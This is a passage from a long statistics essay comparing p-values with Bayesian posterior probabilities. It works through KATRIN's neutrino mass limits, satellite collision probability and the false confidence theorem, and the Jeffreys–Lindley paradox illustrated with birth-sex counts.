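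The posterior never excludes every allowed mass, but it can make a strange result look ordinary. At x = −5s it is concentrated near zero, with a 95% limit of about 0.6s. The p-value for μ = 0 is about 3 in 10 million, which suggests that the model is wrong. The posterior still contains this information, because someone who knows s could work out x from how steeply it falls, but a reader who sees only the limit would miss it.

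Guth and Namjoo's Bayesian, who learns only that the estimate was x or lower, gets yet another limit. With x = −s and the same flat prior, her 95% limit is 1.26s instead of 1.41s, because she has to allow for estimates much lower than −s.

### Why the posterior can't test for zero mass

The prior gives no density to negative values of μ and no probability to the single value zero, so the posterior probability that μ ≤ 0 is zero whatever the data. It therefore can't match the p-value from a test of zero mass, which depends on the data. In such a test, high estimates are evidence against zero, so KATRIN's best fit gives a p-value of Φ(0.14/0.13) = 0.86, while a best fit of +0.65 eV², five standard errors above zero, would give about 3 in 10 million.

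A Bayesian who wants to test whether the neutrino mass is zero has to give that exact value some prior probability, as one can when testing whether boys and girls are equally likely at birth. There is little reason to do this for the mass KATRIN measures, since other experiments have already shown that it is not zero. In the 2025 thesis *An Optimized Bayesian Analysis Framework for the KATRIN Experiment*, Xu puts its lowest possible value at 0.009 or 0.050 eV, depending on which of the three neutrino masses is the smallest. Moving the lower boundary for the squared mass from zero to 0.0025 eV², the square of 0.050 eV, would hardly affect KATRIN's limit.

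### Flat in the mass or in its square

The flat prior is on m², but people want to know m. A prior can't be flat in both, just as it can't be flat in both a standard deviation and its variance. The question is how much KATRIN's limit changes if the prior is flat in m instead.

We can check this with a normal likelihood for m², centred on −0.14 eV². The standard error should be 0.13, the upward error, since the prior removes everything below zero. For the prior flat in m², the 90% limit is the c at which

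Φ((−0.14 − c)/0.13) = 0.1 × Φ(−0.14/0.13) = 0.014

This gives c = 0.145 eV², or a mass of 0.38 eV.

For the prior flat in m, the posterior density of m is proportional to

exp(−(m² + 0.14)² / (2 × 0.13²)), for m ≥ 0

and 90% of its area lies below 0.31 eV. So the limit drops from 0.38 to 0.31 eV just because "flat" refers to a different scale. In terms of m², the second prior has a density proportional to 1/m, which piles up near zero.

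A prior flat in the logarithm of the mass is worse. It has infinite area near zero, and the area stays infinite after the data are included because they are compatible with tiny masses. The prior therefore needs a lowest mass, and the resulting limit depends on the value chosen. *Forecasting neutrino masses from combining KATRIN and the CMB* (2007) compared all three priors on simulated KATRIN data and started the logarithmic one at 0.007 eV. With the real measurement, starting at 0.007 eV gives an upper limit of 0.19 eV, and starting at 0.0007 eV gives 0.14 eV.

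*β-Decay Spectrum, Response Function and Statistical Model for Neutrino Mass Measurements* (2018) nevertheless describes KATRIN's posterior as rather insensitive to the prior. Its example is a normal prior on m² with a standard deviation of 1 eV², which gives almost the same limit as a flat one. The limits do agree, but the normal prior is also nearly flat over the few tenths of an eV² that the data allow. Changing a prior's width on one scale is a much weaker check than changing the scale itself.

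There are good reasons to prefer the prior flat in m². The error of the estimate is roughly the same whatever the true m² is, so this is the Jeffreys prior, which gives the same limit whether it is derived for m or m². *Confidence belts on bounded parameters* reaches that limit without a prior, by taking the p-value function, removing the part below zero and rescaling the rest. P-values don't depend on whether the hypothesis is about m or m², so this limit is 0.38 eV on either scale.

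The prior flat in m also has poor coverage. If the true m² is two standard errors above zero, the 90% upper limit from this prior lies above the true value in only about 84% of repeated experiments. With the prior flat in m², coverage is at least 90% for every true value of m². But neither argument shows that anyone's beliefs about the neutrino are flat in m², and a physicist who thinks small masses more plausible should get a tighter limit.

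KATRIN's Bayesian work has mostly used the squared mass. *Analysis methods for the first KATRIN neutrino-mass measurement* (2021) used a prior flat in m² above zero and left a prior flat in m to future work. In a June 2026 talk, *Direct Neutrino Mass Measurement and beyond with the KATRIN Experiment*, Schwemmer said that a full Bayesian analysis of the latest data with different priors was complete and gave consistent results, and that a publication was in preparation.

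### Guaranteed coverage

Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, wanted intervals that are never empty but keep their stated coverage. For each possible true value, their method ranks the possible estimates by the likelihood of that true value divided by the likelihood of the best-fitting allowed value. For an estimate x, the best-fitting allowed value is x itself, or zero if x is negative. The method then collects estimates into a set, highest ratio first, until their total probability reaches, say, 90%. The interval consists of every true value whose set includes the estimate actually obtained.

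Whatever the true value is, this interval contains it in 90% of repeated experiments. The 95% CLs limit has more than its nominal coverage, which physicists who care about coverage consider a waste of data. Let μ be the true value and x* the estimate that would put the limit exactly at μ. The limit falls below μ whenever the estimate is below x*, and by the definition of CLs that has probability 0.05 × Φ(x*/s), which is always less than 5%. The coverage is about 97% at μ = 2s and 99.9% at μ = s.

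A drawback of exact coverage is that Feldman–Cousins limits become very tight after a low result. The 95% limit is 1.10s for x = −s and 0.62s for x = −2s. The flat-prior limit shrinks too, but more slowly. For very negative x it is about 3s²/|x|, compared with 1.35s²/|x| for Feldman–Cousins.

Suppose two experiments count events and both see none. With a flat prior, the 90% limit on the signal is 2.3 events for both, however much background they expected. The Feldman–Cousins limit falls as the expected background rises, so the experiment that expected more background gets the tighter limit, which looks especially odd. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) gives a similar case in which an experiment expects five background events and sees one. The Feldman–Cousins limit is 1.22 events, whereas a flat prior gives 2.67. The paper objects that such low limits look restrictive but are less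 likely to contain the true value.

Feldman and Cousins reply that critics who say this are reading a classical interval as a statement about the probability of the true value given the data. They are correct on this point, because their guarantee is an average over all the results an experiment might produce. They also advise particular caution with limits from results that are unlikely for every allowed value. But a physicist with one result usually wants to know how reliable the interval is for that result, which the guarantee doesn't establish.

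### Limits that don't reward bad luck

The published limits for KATRIN can be set beside those from the normal approximation:

| Method | 90% upper limit on the mass |
| --- | --- |
| P-value alone | 0.16 eV |
| Feldman–Cousins (published) | 0.31 eV |
| Posterior, flat in m | 0.31 eV |
| Posterior, flat in m² (CLs) | 0.38 eV |
| Lokhov–Tkachov (published) | 0.45 eV |

The approximation seems good enough for this purpose, since it gives 0.32 eV for Feldman–Cousins and 0.46 eV for Lokhov–Tkachov.

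KATRIN's main limit comes from the Lokhov–Tkachov method, which also has guaranteed coverage. It gives the same limit for every negative best fit, so a downward fluctuation can't make the limit tighter than this value. The value is the experiment's sensitivity, which is roughly the limit a best fit of exactly zero would give.

The KATRIN collaboration has a particular reason to want this. According to *KATRIN experiment*, if the model omits a blur of variance σ² in the electrons' energies, the estimate of m² falls by 2σ². An overlooked blur with σ = 0.26 eV would be enough to produce the whole −0.14 eV². With Feldman–Cousins or a flat prior, such a mistake would give the experiment a tighter upper limit.

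Something like this nearly happened when the KATRIN physicists corrected their first analysis. They had found an error in how they combined the data from one campaign, and they also revised several other inputs. The best fit moved from −0.05 to −0.14 eV², and the upward error grew from 0.11 to 0.13 eV². The Feldman–Cousins limit would have tightened from about 0.37 eV (by the normal approximation) to 0.31 eV, even though the physicists had become less certain. The flat-prior limit would have barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.38 eV. The Lokhov–Tkachov limit rose from 0.43 to 0.45 eV, as one would hope when the uncertainty grows.

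The method gives the same limit however far below zero the best fit is. This is a drawback because, if the model is right, a best fit of −0.14 eV² is better evidence for a small mass than a best fit of zero. With a prior flat in m², the posterior probability that the mass is below KATRIN's limit of 0.45 eV is about 97%, and that it is below the Feldman–Cousins limit of 0.31 eV is about 75%. Both are 90% confidence limits, so the confidence level is a poor guide to what a Bayesian should believe after this result.

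Neutrino experiments report different kinds of limit. *Improved Limit on the Effective Electron Neutrino Mass with the ECHo-1k Experiment* (Ahrens and Mantegazzini, 2026) reports its limit of 15 eV as a 90% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The difference in method would matter when comparing two experiments of similar precision, but it hardly matters here because one limit is more than thirty times the other.

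KATRIN finished taking data in October 2025, after 1,000 days of measurement (Mertens 2025, *Light, lighter, neutrinos*). Schwemmer expects a final sensitivity of about 0.3 eV, which implies a standard error for m² of roughly 0.055 eV². If the mass were 0.4 eV, the best fit would typically be about three standard errors above zero, and the boundary would barely affect the upper limit. If the mass is much smaller than 0.3 eV, the best fit could easily be negative again, and the limit would still depend on the method used to calculate it.

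## Satellite collision warnings: a hypothesis that covers a small region

Satellite operators regularly receive warnings that another object will pass close to one of their satellites. Tracking gives an estimate of where the two will pass, but its error is often far larger than the objects. Operators use the estimate and its error to calculate a probability of collision, which amounts to a posterior probability under a flat prior. This probability can be thousands of times smaller than the p-value for the hypothesis that the objects will collide. The two measures disagree because a collision requires the position to lie in a very small region. This happens even though the errors are roughly normal and the position, unlike a neutrino's squared mass, has no boundary.

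### The calculation in two dimensions

Most close passes are so fast that analysts can treat the motion as a straight line and look only at the plane perpendicular to it. One object sits at the centre of this plane, and the other crosses the plane at an unknown point θ. They collide if the distance from θ to the centre is at most R, their combined radius.

Tracking supplies an estimate x of θ. Suppose its error is normal, with standard error s along each axis. (Real errors are usually much larger in one direction.) A flat prior over the plane gives a posterior shaped like a round hill centred on x, and the collision probability is the share of the hill that stands on the disc of radius R:

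P(collision | x) = ∫ (1/2πs²) exp(−|θ − x|²/2s²) dθ, over all θ within R of the centre

Engineers developed this calculation for the Space Shuttle and seldom describe it as Bayesian. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) point out in *Space Oddity?* that the integral gives the probability that a new estimate would land in the disc if the true position were x. It can be read as a probability about the true position only under a flat prior.

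When the estimated miss distance is zero, the integral is 1 − exp(−R²/2s²), where R is the combined radius and s is the standard error on each axis. For a combined radius of 10 m, the collision probability is about 0.00125 if s is 200 m and about 0.12 if s is 20 m.

For the hypothesis that the objects will collide, the p-value is the probability of an estimated miss distance at least as large as the observed one, calculated at the point in the disc where that probability is highest. The observed distance is zero metres, and no estimate can be smaller, so the p-value is 1 with either standard error. Worse tracking therefore leaves the p-value unchanged, although it lowers the posterior probability of a collision by a factor of about a hundred.

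For an estimated miss distance d, and a disc that is small compared with s, the two are approximately

p ≈ exp(−d²/2s²)

P(collision | x) ≈ p × πR²/2πs²

The posterior is the p-value multiplied by the ratio of the disc's area to an area that grows with the uncertainty. This ratio comes from the flat prior, which weights every region in proportion to its size. In the sleep drug trial, the null hypothesis covered half of the line, so its share didn't shrink as the uncertainty grew.

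Here are the exact figures for an estimated miss distance of 200 m:

| Standard error on each axis | Collision probability | P-value for "they will collide" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 0.000007 | 0.0004 |
| 141 m | 0.0009 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.98 |

Operators typically consider a manoeuvre when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000, according to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman). They would therefore dismiss the passes in the first and last rows. The probability is low in the first row because good tracking shows that the objects will probably miss, and in the last row because the tracking is too poor to show much. Engineers call the second effect "probability dilution".

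For a fixed standard error, the collision probability and the p-value both fall as the estimated miss distance grows, so an analyst can convert one into the other. In that sense they carry the same information. But they rank passes differently when the standard errors vary, and operators have to compare such passes every day.

Dilution also affects how often operators would dismiss a real collision. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 estimates for two objects heading straight for each other, with a combined radius of 10 m and a standard error of 100 m. The collision probability was below the threshold of 1 in 10,000 for 2% of the estimates. An operator who took the threshold to mean that she would miss one collision in 10,000 would miss one in 50. By the same calculation, she would miss 8% with a standard error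 of 200 m and half with 500 m. Above about 707 m she would miss all of them, because the collision probability could not reach the threshold for any estimate.

### The false confidence theorem

In 2019, Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson argued that dilution is one case of a more general problem. Their false confidence theorem applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, provided the distribution has a bounded density. According to the theorem, for any true value, any degree of belief below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is a false hypothesis to which the method will give at least that degree of belief at least that often.

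The proof uses a disc around the true position. The posterior probability inside the disc can't exceed the highest posterior density times the disc's area, so a small enough disc gets almost none. The hypothesis that the position lies outside the disc is false, but it gets all the remaining probability. With a standard error of 200 m, a disc of radius 63 m never gets more than 5%, so this false hypothesis always gets at least 95%.

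This can look like a trick. A commenter on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a LessWrong post, compares it to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole after the shot. Anyone asked beforehand would rightly have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside the circle. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) concedes that the theorem shows only that such hypotheses exist, and that this alone may not be a serious concern.

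The objection is weaker for satellites, because the sizes of the objects fix the collision disc in advance, and "they will miss" is the one hypothesis operators care about. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, finds that the hypotheses affected by false confidence are, roughly, those that cover everything outside a convex region. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) A disc is convex, so "they will miss" is one of these hypotheses. Martin also notes that linear hypotheses, such as "drug 2 is no better", are known to be safe.

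### Measures that don't add up to one

Balch, Martin and Ferson proposed replacing probabilities with measures that behave like p-values. In one version, each exact position θ gets its own p-value, exp(−|x − θ|²/2s²), where x is the estimate and s its standard error, and a region gets the largest p-value of any position in it. If the estimate is at the centre of the collision region and the standard error is 200 m, a collision gets 1 and a miss gets 0.999. Both are highly plausible, so the data don't settle whether the satellites will collide. The probabilities of a collision and a miss can't both be this high, because they must add up to 1.

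*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains why these measures avoid false confidence. The hypothesis "they will miss" covers a huge number of exact positions, all of which are false if the objects are going to collide. Each position has a tiny posterior probability, but the total can be close to 1. These measures take the largest value instead of the total, so the tiny values don't accumulate.

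Under the proposal, the operator can dismiss a pass only if the collision disc lies wholly outside, say, the 95% confidence region around the estimate. This region has a radius of about 490 m when the standard error is 200 m, and about 2.4 km when it is 1,000 m. If the objects are going to collide, she will dismiss the pass at most 5% of the time, however poor the tracking.

Elkantassi and Davison reformulate the problem. Given the true positions and velocities, the objects either will collide or won't, so the true collision probability is 0 or 1, and the number operators calculate is only an estimate of it. The estimate rises and falls as tracking improves but eventually settles at 0 or 1, so Elkantassi and Davison see nothing paradoxical in dilution. They suggest that operators instead estimate the miss distance, with a confidence interval and a p-value for the hypothesis that it equals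 some safety limit.

Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, prove that the simplest approximation to this p-value is never below the collision probability. When the estimate lies outside the disc, a straight line can be drawn that touches the disc and separates it from the estimate. The approximate p-value equals the flat-prior probability of the disc's side of the line. That side is a one-sided hypothesis like Student's, so the posterior and the p-value agree about it. The disc is only a small part of that side, so its posterior probability is lower. The approximation is rough when tracking is poor. For an estimate at the centre, it gives 0.52 with a standard error of 200 m and 0.69 with 20 m, while the exact p-value is 1 in both cases.

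### The cost of asking for proof of safety

Balch set out the standard behind the proposal in C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020): "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." Hejduk and colleagues, who work on NASA's collision warnings, think the burden of proof should be reversed. Manoeuvres can fail, and they interrupt a satellite's work. Operators also already accept the risk from objects too small to track, which make up about 95% of those that could destroy a satellite, so Hejduk and colleagues see no reason to treat a poorly tracked object more strictly than an untracked one.

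They also counted manoeuvres among the passes affected by dilution in a sample of about 11,000. Two days before closest approach, the usual threshold required 48 manoeuvres and the rule based on the 95% region required 364.

Elkantassi and colleagues found a larger gap in a NASA dataset of about 75,000 passes, none of which ended in a collision. The collision probability was at least 1 in 10,000 for 315 passes, while the p-value was at least that high for 11,576. Raising the p-value threshold to 0.1 still left 5,246 alarms and excluded 79 of the 315 passes.

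The one well-known collision between two intact satellites doesn't clearly support either side. In February 2009 the American satellite Iridium 33 hit the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251. Using an estimated miss distance of 698 m, Elkantassi and Davison calculate a collision probability of about 1 in 90,000, which would not have prompted a manoeuvre. Their p-value for a miss distance of 20 m is 0.001 or 0.007, depending on the approximation. Either would have raised an alarm at a threshold of 0.0001. But Carpenter and colleagues suggest a threshold of around 1% for p-values, and at exactly 1% neither would have raised one.

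### When a low probability is right

Most close passes are misses, so a low probability of collision is often the right answer. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not side by side, although nothing we know shows that they are far apart.

Operators only examine objects that pass through a certain volume around the satellite, so a more realistic prior is flat within that volume and zero outside. Carpenter and colleagues find that this barely changes the collision probability once tracking is reasonably good. But it does give a collision a prior probability, equal to the area of the disc divided by the area examined, which is typically about 1 in a million. With an estimate at the centre and a standard error of 200 m, the tracking data raise this more than a thousandfold, to 0.00125. The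 posterior is still low because the prior was so low.

The posterior probability of a collision can rise even when the p-value is small. With an estimated miss distance of 200 m and a standard error of 50 m, the p-value is 0.0004, which most people would call strong evidence against a collision. Yet the posterior probability of a collision rises from 1 in a million to about 7 in a million. An estimate four standard errors from the centre fits a collision badly, but it fits most of the other positions in the area even worse. The posterior probability rises because it depends on how the collision hypothesis compares with these alternatives, while the p-value only measures how badly that hypothesis fits.

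If true positions are spread evenly over the area, the collision probabilities are correct on average. Of all the passes given a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 1,000 will end in a collision, however poor the tracking. The false confidence theorem instead holds the true position fixed and describes the results of repeated tracking. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats this as a special case of using the wrong prior, since the correct prior for a fixed position would put all its probability there. Both descriptions are accurate, and an operator's probabilities can be correct across thousands of passes even if nearly every pass that ends in a collision was given a low one.

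The evenly spread prior is an assumption, and it is hard to improve on. Carpenter and colleagues tried estimating a prior from past passes, but the fitted curve rises so steeply near zero that, taken literally, it implies an absurd collision probability of almost 4% for two objects with a combined radius of 10 m. They warn that numerical problems may have distorted the fit.

They also took 19,317 real passes and constructed a hit and a miss from each. When the misses were close to hits, the p-value separated the two groups better than the collision probability did. This result depends on how they placed the misses. If misses are spread evenly over an area of fixed size, the collision probability is proportional to the likelihood ratio between a hit and a miss. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking then detects more hits for the same number of false alarms.

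A diluted probability can therefore be a sound basis for deciding whether to manoeuvre, provided the prior is about right. Elkantassi and Davison show that a threshold of 1 in 10,000 amounts to treating a collision as roughly 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. But a low, diluted probability does not mean that tracking has shown the satellite to be safe, and Hejduk and colleagues agree.

### Stein's example

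Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, work through a case with an estimated miss distance of 5 and a standard error of 2.5 on each axis. Errors in two dimensions tend to make the estimated distance too large, since more of the plane around the true position lies farther from the centre than closer to it. Correcting for this lowers the estimate, and the median from their p-value function is 4.29. The flat-prior posterior has a median of 5.61, which is even higher than the uncorrected estimate.

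Charles Stein described an extreme version in *An Example of Wide Discrepancy Between Fiducial and Confidence Intervals* (1959). He was criticizing Fisher's prior-free distributions, which in this problem are the same as flat-prior posteriors. Suppose we have k unknown means θ₁, …, θₖ and take one normal measurement xᵢ of each, with standard error 1. We want to know the sum of the squared means, Σθᵢ².

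Each measurement is its true mean plus an error with variance 1, so over repeated samples

E(Σxᵢ²) = Σθᵢ² + k

The sum of the squared measurements is therefore too large by k on average, and an unbiased estimate is Σxᵢ² − k. Under flat priors, the posterior for each θᵢ is normal with mean xᵢ and variance 1, so

E(Σθᵢ² | x) = Σxᵢ² + k

The posterior mean adds k and the unbiased estimate subtracts it, so the two differ by 2k. In the satellite problem, k = 2 and the two estimates of the squared miss distance differ by 4s².

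The gap becomes very large when there are many means. Suppose there are 100 means, all equal to 1, so their squares sum to 100. The squared measurements will add up to about 200. If they add up to exactly 200, the unbiased estimate of the true sum is 100, but the posterior mean is 300, with a standard deviation of about 32. The hypothesis that the true sum is 100 or less is correct, and its p-value is about 0.5, but its posterior probability is less than one in a trillion.

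Each flat prior gives a sensible posterior for its own mean, but combining them causes a problem. In two dimensions, doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, so a flat prior gives the larger disc four times the weight. In 100 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its weight by 2¹⁰⁰, and 100 measurements aren't enough to overcome that.

Plante (1984) shows in *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example* that, with enough means, the same set of values can come from two standard procedures, one with coverage close to zero and the other with coverage close to 100%. So a procedure's coverage doesn't settle how much to trust a particular set it has produced.

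A Bayesian can fix Stein's example by making the prior flat in the distance from the centre, with every direction equally probable. If there are 100 means and the squared measurements add up to 200, the posterior for the sum of the squared means then peaks close to 100. This prior is no longer flat for the individual means.

The same change helps less with satellites. When the estimate is at the centre, a prior flat in the miss distance raises the collision probability from 0.00125 to 0.04 for a standard error of 200 m, and from 0.12 to 0.38 for 20 m, but worse tracking still makes the satellite look safer. As the tracking becomes useless, the posterior under any ordinary prior returns to the prior probability, whereas the p-value approaches 1. To match the p-value, a Bayesian would have to start out almost certain of a collision, as with Fay and colleagues' null preference priors for the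 coin.

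## Boys and girls at birth: testing an exact value

A flat prior gives a small collision region a little probability because the region has some area, but it gives an exact value zero probability. To test whether a newborn's chance of being a boy is exactly 1/2, a Bayesian therefore has to reserve some prior probability for that value, as with a neutrino mass of exactly zero. The posterior can then support a hypothesis even when the two-sided p-value is low enough to reject it.

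In the standard example, a city records the births of 49,581 boys and 48,870 girls, so 50.36% of its 98,451 newborns are boys. We write θ for the chance that a newborn is a boy and treat the births as independent.

### Three calculations from the same births

If θ is exactly 1/2, the number of boys has a mean of 49,225.5 and a standard deviation of √98,451/2, or about 156.9. The city's count is 355.5 above the mean, which gives a z-value of 2.27 and a two-sided p-value of 0.023. At the usual 5% level, this is significant evidence that boys and girls are not equally likely.

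The Bayesian test puts half the prior probability on θ = 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly between 0 and 1. If θ = 1/2, the probability of exactly 49,581 boys is 0.000195. Under the alternative, the probability of this count is its average over all values of θ. To find that average, suppose we scatter 98,452 points at random between 0 and 1, let the first point be θ, and count each of the others as a boy if it lands below θ. The number of boys then depends only on the first point's rank among all the points, and every rank is equally likely. So every count from 0 to 98,451 has the same probability, 1/98,452, or about 0.0000102.

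The Bayes factor for equal chances is 0.000195/0.0000102, or about 19. Since the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the posterior probability that θ is exactly 1/2 is 19/20, or 0.95.

Now drop the lump at 1/2 and keep only the uniform prior. The posterior is practically a normal curve centred on 0.5036 with a standard deviation of 0.0016. The area at or below 1/2 is 0.012, so the probability that boys are not likelier than girls equals the one-sided p-value. (As with the six coin flips, the exact match is with the mid-p-value, but with this many births the two differ by only 0.0001.)

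An analyst who uses the uniform prior alone is 98.8% sure that boys are likelier. Adding a lump of prior probability at exactly equal chances makes the analyst 95% sure that neither sex is likelier. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (Yin and Shi, 2020) finds the same pattern with 28,298 boys and 27,801 girls. The two-sided p-value is 0.036, and the posterior probability of equal chances is 0.954 with the lump. The uniform prior alone gives a probability of 0.018 that boys are not likelier.

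The Bayes factor favors equal chances by 19 to 1, even though the best-fitting value, 0.5036, makes the births 13 times as probable as 1/2 does. This is because the alternative averages over every value from 0 to 1, and most of them fit terribly. Averaging has the same effect as multiplying the best fit by the width of the range that fits well, which is about 0.004. The births are therefore about 13 × 0.004, or 1/19, as probable under the alternative as under equal chances.

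### The same p-value in larger samples

If the number of births and the prior are fixed, the posterior probability that boys and girls are equally likely falls steadily as the number of boys moves away from half the births. Each two-sided p-value therefore corresponds to one posterior probability, and an analyst who knows the number of births and the prior can convert either into the other. In that sense they carry the same information, although the p-value of 0.023 and the posterior probability of 0.95 suggest opposite conclusions.

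The conversion from p-value to posterior probability depends on the number of births. Nine boys in ten births, 536 in 1,000 and 49,581 in 98,451 all give two-sided p-values between 0.02 and 0.03. With the lump and the uniform prior, the posterior probabilities that boys and girls are equally likely are 0.10, 0.65 and 0.95.

A normal mean shows the reason more clearly. Let x be an estimate with standard error s, and let the null hypothesis be that the true value θ is zero. Under the null hypothesis, x is normal with mean 0 and variance s². Under the alternative, give θ a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Then x is the sum of θ and an independent error, so its variance is s² + τ². The Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is the ratio of the two densities at x:

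BF = [exp(−x²/2s²)/s] ÷ [exp(−x²/2(s² + τ²))/√(s² + τ²)]

Writing z for x/s and r for τ²/s², this becomes

BF = √(1 + r) × exp(−½z² × r/(1 + r))

If the hypotheses are initially equally probable, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is BF/(1 + BF). With n observations that each have standard deviation σ, s² is σ²/n, so r = n when the prior has τ = σ.

Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, calculate the posterior probability of the null hypothesis for this prior, which is close to one that Jeffreys recommended. (This is James Berger. Casella's co-author was Roger Berger.)

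| Two-sided p-value | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.124 |

In each row, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis dips at first. With one observation, the prior is no wider than the standard error, so the two hypotheses lead to similar estimates and are hard to tell apart from the data. The probability then rises because, once r is large, the exponential factor depends almost entirely on z while the square root keeps growing. At p = 0.05, the probability reaches 95% at about 17,000 observations and approaches 1 as the number of observations increases.

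Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Jeffreys described the effect in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957. A fixed p-value of 0.05 puts the estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, but the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 observations the estimate is 0.196σ, and with 10,000 it is 0.0196σ. In a comment on Berger and Sellke's article, Stephen Vardeman wrote that nobody should find the result surprising. The estimate moves towards the lump of prior probability at zero and away from nearly all the values that the alternative allows.

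One reply is that the z-value doesn't stay fixed as a single study grows. If the null hypothesis is false, it tends to increase with the sample. Suppose the city keeps recording births and the proportion of boys stays at 0.5036. After about 228,000 births, the posterior probability of equal chances has fallen to 1/2 and the p-value is 0.0006. After 400,000, the posterior probability is about 0.015 and the p-value is about 5 in a million. Both measures eventually count against equal chances, but the posterior needs more births to do so.

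This reply deals with one growing study, but the paradox still matters to someone who reads two finished studies of different sizes and treats p = 0.05 as equally strong evidence in both. A frequentist could correct for this by requiring smaller p-values from larger samples. For example, a significance level of 1/√n would require a p-value below 0.003 for the city's births. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) revives Jeffreys's approximation of the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis, about 3p√n, which gives 22 for these births.

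### Why a vaguer prior doesn't lead back to the p-value

The sample size enters the formula only through r, the prior variance divided by the squared standard error. A wider prior therefore has the same effect as more data. If the z-values are equal, 10 observations with τ = 10σ give the same posterior probability as 1,000 observations with τ = σ.

Maurice Bartlett made this point in 1957 in a comment on Lindley's article. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls his comment a crucial correction. In *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, Villa and Walker (2015) state the point in general terms: the posterior probability of the null hypothesis tends to 1 as uncertainty about the parameter under the alternative increases.

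The fertiliser trial had an estimate of 2 kg and a standard error of 1 kg. Here are the results from the same normal priors, with and without a lump at zero:

| Prior standard deviation | No lump: probability of zero or less | Half the prior at zero: probability of exactly zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kg | 0.079 | 0.34 |
| 3 kg | 0.029 | 0.34 |
| 10 kg | 0.023 | 0.58 |
| 100 kg | 0.023 | 0.93 |
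| 1,000 kg | 0.023 | 0.993 |

Making the prior vaguer brings the posterior probability towards the one-sided p-value if the prior has no lump, but towards 1, whatever the data, if it has one. The data count against the null hypothesis if the prior standard deviation is below about 7 kg and in its favour if it is above, except for extremely narrow priors that hardly differ from the null hypothesis. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) uses examples like this to argue that a Bayes factor doesn't summarise the data alone.

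A prior that is flat over the whole line makes the problem worse because its height is arbitrary, so it can be multiplied by any constant. The constant cancels in an ordinary posterior, but in a test of an exact value it multiplies only the alternative's side of the comparison, so the Bayes factor can be any positive number.

Casella and Berger show that a vague prior counts against whichever hypothesis it is spread over, null or alternative. If the null hypothesis is "zero or less" and the analyst fixes the prior on the positive side but spreads it ever more widely over the negative side, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis tends to 0. In Student's sleep drug trial, the flat prior was equally vague on both sides of zero, so the effect cancelled out. When the null hypothesis is a single point, the prior can't be spread over it, so nothing offsets the vagueness of the alternative.

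A prior called "non-informative" can still strongly affect the result of a test on the birth data. Yin and Shi try Beta(α, α) priors with α as small as one in a million, and the posterior probability that boys are not likelier than girls stays close to the one-sided p-value. These priors assume that almost all newborns are girls or almost all are boys, since they put nearly all their mass near 0 and 1. They have little effect on the posterior because there are so many births and no lump of prior probability at exactly 1/2. But if the prior includes such a lump and Beta(0.01, 0.01) describes the alternative, the Bayes factor for equal chances rises from 19 to about 970, because Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts very little probability near the observed proportion.

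### How low the posterior probability can go

Since the answer depends on the prior under the alternative, Berger and Sellke looked for the prior that gives the null hypothesis the lowest posterior probability. They kept half the prior probability on the null value and let the distribution of the other half vary within four classes. Edwards, Lindman and Savage had published several of these lower bounds in 1963, but few statisticians knew of them. The last column shows the same calculation for the city's births.

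| Priors allowed under the alternative | Lowest posterior for p = 0.05 | Lowest posterior for the births |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| symmetric about the null value | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| symmetric and never rising away from it | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| normal, centred on it | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The lowest figure in each column comes from putting all of the alternative's probability on the observed estimate, which requires seeing the data first. Berger and Sellke consider the third class a reasonable standard of objectivity because it favours no particular alternative. For the births, the prior in this class least favourable to equal chances is flat between about 0.495 and 0.505. It still gives equal chances a posterior probability of 0.19, eight times the two-sided p-value.

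Pratt's complaint about small lower bounds doesn't apply here, because these bounds are large. Berger and Sellke also calculate what prior would give a posterior probability of 0.05 for the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05. An analyst who uses symmetric priors would have to give the null a prior probability of only 0.15 and give the other 0.85 the symmetric shape that best fits the data.

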